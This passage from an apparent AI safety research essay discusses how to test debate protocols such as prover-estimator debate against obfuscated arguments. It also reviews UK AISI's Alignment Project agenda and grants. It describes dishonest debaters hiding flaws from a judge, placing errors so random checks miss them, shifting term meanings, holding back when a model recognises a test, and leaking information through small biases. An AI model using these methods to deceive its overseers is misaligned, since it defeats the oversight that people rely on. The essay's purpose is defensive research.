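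| Result | What it supports | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments lose even in ordinary debate | Nothing about the new protocol. The flaws may have been easy to find, the attacker weak, or the judge suspicious for another reason. | Check again that the flaws are hidden, use larger arguments, and give the attacker prepared ones. |
| Obfuscated arguments win under both protocols | This version of the new protocol does not stop this attack. The theory may still be right if the experiment did not meet its assumptions. | Ask the honest debater privately whether it can find the flaw. Test the judge on final subclaims, and in prover-estimator debate, train the estimator further. |
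| Obfuscated arguments lose under the new protocol, but matched honest arguments lose too | The protocol resists the attack but cannot confirm correct answers that need arguments like these. | Measure how sensitive the honest arguments are to errors, then let the honest debater choose less sensitive ones. |
| Obfuscated arguments lose under the new protocol, and matched honest arguments win | The protocol can tell the two kinds apart at the tested sizes and against this attacker. | Train new attackers against the protocol, then try larger arguments, other subjects and human judges. |

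If honest arguments also lose, that may be what the theory predicts. Both prover-estimator debate and its successor give little or no protection to a correct argument that needs all of its many steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this by saying that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. That seems reasonable for a review of scientific papers, but less so for a long mathematical proof, in which every step may be nearly certain. These losses matter more if many of the developer's questions need such arguments.

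Some results are good enough to suggest a flaw in the experiment. Suppose a judge using the protocol checks only 20 steps, yet seems able to tell correct 1,024-step conjunctions from ones with a single false step. The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* implies that this should take roughly 900 checks if the only way to learn about a step is to ask for a human judgment. The judge may have noticed traces of editing, or the debaters may have known which steps were false. The experimenter should look for leaks like these before crediting the protocol.

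### Attacks the test did not include

The dishonest side may lose only because nobody found the best attack. In their plan for preventing misuse of AI, Shah and colleagues give the red team (the people trying to defeat the safeguards) extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because real attackers may put in more effort. They also recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

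The same approach would suit a debate experiment. The attackers could practice against copies of the judge and the opponent, and could have more computing power than the honest side. People who did not design the protocol should run the attack, unlike in the OpenAI debates, where the researchers mostly tested their own rules.

If the attacker is a model, it may also hold back because it recognizes the test. The ELLIS Institute (2026) has announced a two-year project, funded by the UK government, on models' ability to detect when they are being tested.

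Theorems offer a partial answer because they cover attacks that no red team has thought of. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a wrong answer loses each run with at least a known probability, however the dishonest debater argues. The red team can therefore concentrate on the theorem's assumptions, for example by looking for final subclaims that people tend to misjudge or rules that seem to support a conclusion but do not.

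Ambiguous language is an obvious thing to test first. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater in prover-estimator debate can define a term differently in different subclaims without being penalized. The dishonest debater in the OpenAI iceberg debate did this by changing the meaning of "the iceberg". A theorem that assumes every subclaim has one fixed meaning doesn't protect against this.

The theory also helps with the worry that a stronger model would hide flaws better than a person can. For a given rule, calculating fractional block sensitivity shows how to place errors so that a random check is least likely to catch them. An experimenter can plant flaws this way, and a stronger model could not place them better. However, it could still choose a more misleading rule or word its subclaims more persuasively.

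Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker assurance, because a new prover may require a newly trained estimator. A good result against one prover is therefore weaker evidence about how the protocol will perform against the next.

### Human judges and questions of judgment

Tests with model judges are directly relevant to the safety case, because the sketch uses a model to imitate human judges during training. Experimenters still have to check that the model's judgments match people's and that people's judgments are right. They can give the model and human judges the same final subclaims and look for types of question on which they disagree. Agreement doesn't show that the judgments are right, because a model trained on human answers may learn human biases too.

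In mathematics, the experimenter can compare people's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues say this may not be enough to show that a protocol works, because accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to subjects without known answers, and because nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

A member of UK AISI's alignment team has suggested a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would check whether errors on that fraction could reverse the conclusion and, if so, report that the answer is uncertain. It would then report uncertainty in some cases where it would otherwise give a wrong answer. But if people might be wrong on 1% of the subclaims, a 100-step argument that needs every step would always be reported as uncertain. The earlier example, in which 60 of 90 papers support a claim, would still get an answer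 because overturning it takes 15 errors.

Formal tasks may also make debate look more useful than it would be on research questions. An experienced researcher may know from many past examples that an approach is unpromising, but have no step-by-step argument for it. Buhl and colleagues think this could be a particular problem in AI research. The theorems guarantee success for correct answers only when a suitable argument exists, so they do not cover such cases. Experimenters would have to repeat the test in subjects that rely more on judgment and see whether honest debaters start to lose.

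Even perfect verdicts would not show that the debates are harmless. Holland and colleagues prove that the amount of unrelated information a debater conveys through small biases in its reports can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, and argue that evaluations should cover what the transcript conveys as well as the verdict.

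### What the Alignment Project asks for

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025. Its research agenda covers much of what a test of obfuscation still needs. AISI asks for a dataset of questions on which obfuscation could win, and for tests in which the judge cannot see everything an agent does. It also wants realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse. A test built from such problems would go out of date more slowly than most benchmarks.

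UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten problems in the theory of debate, including these:

- Bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate without allowing obfuscated arguments to win.
- Prove that finding a good estimator takes exponential time, or find reasonable assumptions under which it does not.
- Design a protocol that prevents exploration hacking.
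- Allow the estimator to block questions that exploit human bias.
- Handle arguments with an unavoidable weak point, such as the interpretation of the question.

The last problem will probably affect most real debates. The current theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, already knows where these weak points are, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Elsewhere in the agenda, it asks how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent, and whether a protocol could guarantee a model's honest best guess when it cannot guarantee a correct answer.

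*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes progress on defining stability, which the agenda also asks about, and on the search for an estimator, which its protocol avoids. It does not solve human bias or exploration hacking.

The British government announced the first awards in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them. The first is an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, the second applies economic theory to the control of AI systems, and the third aims to make training more predictable. None of them tests obfuscated arguments. Another grant may fund such a test, but as of October 2026 no results from one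 appear to be public.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.
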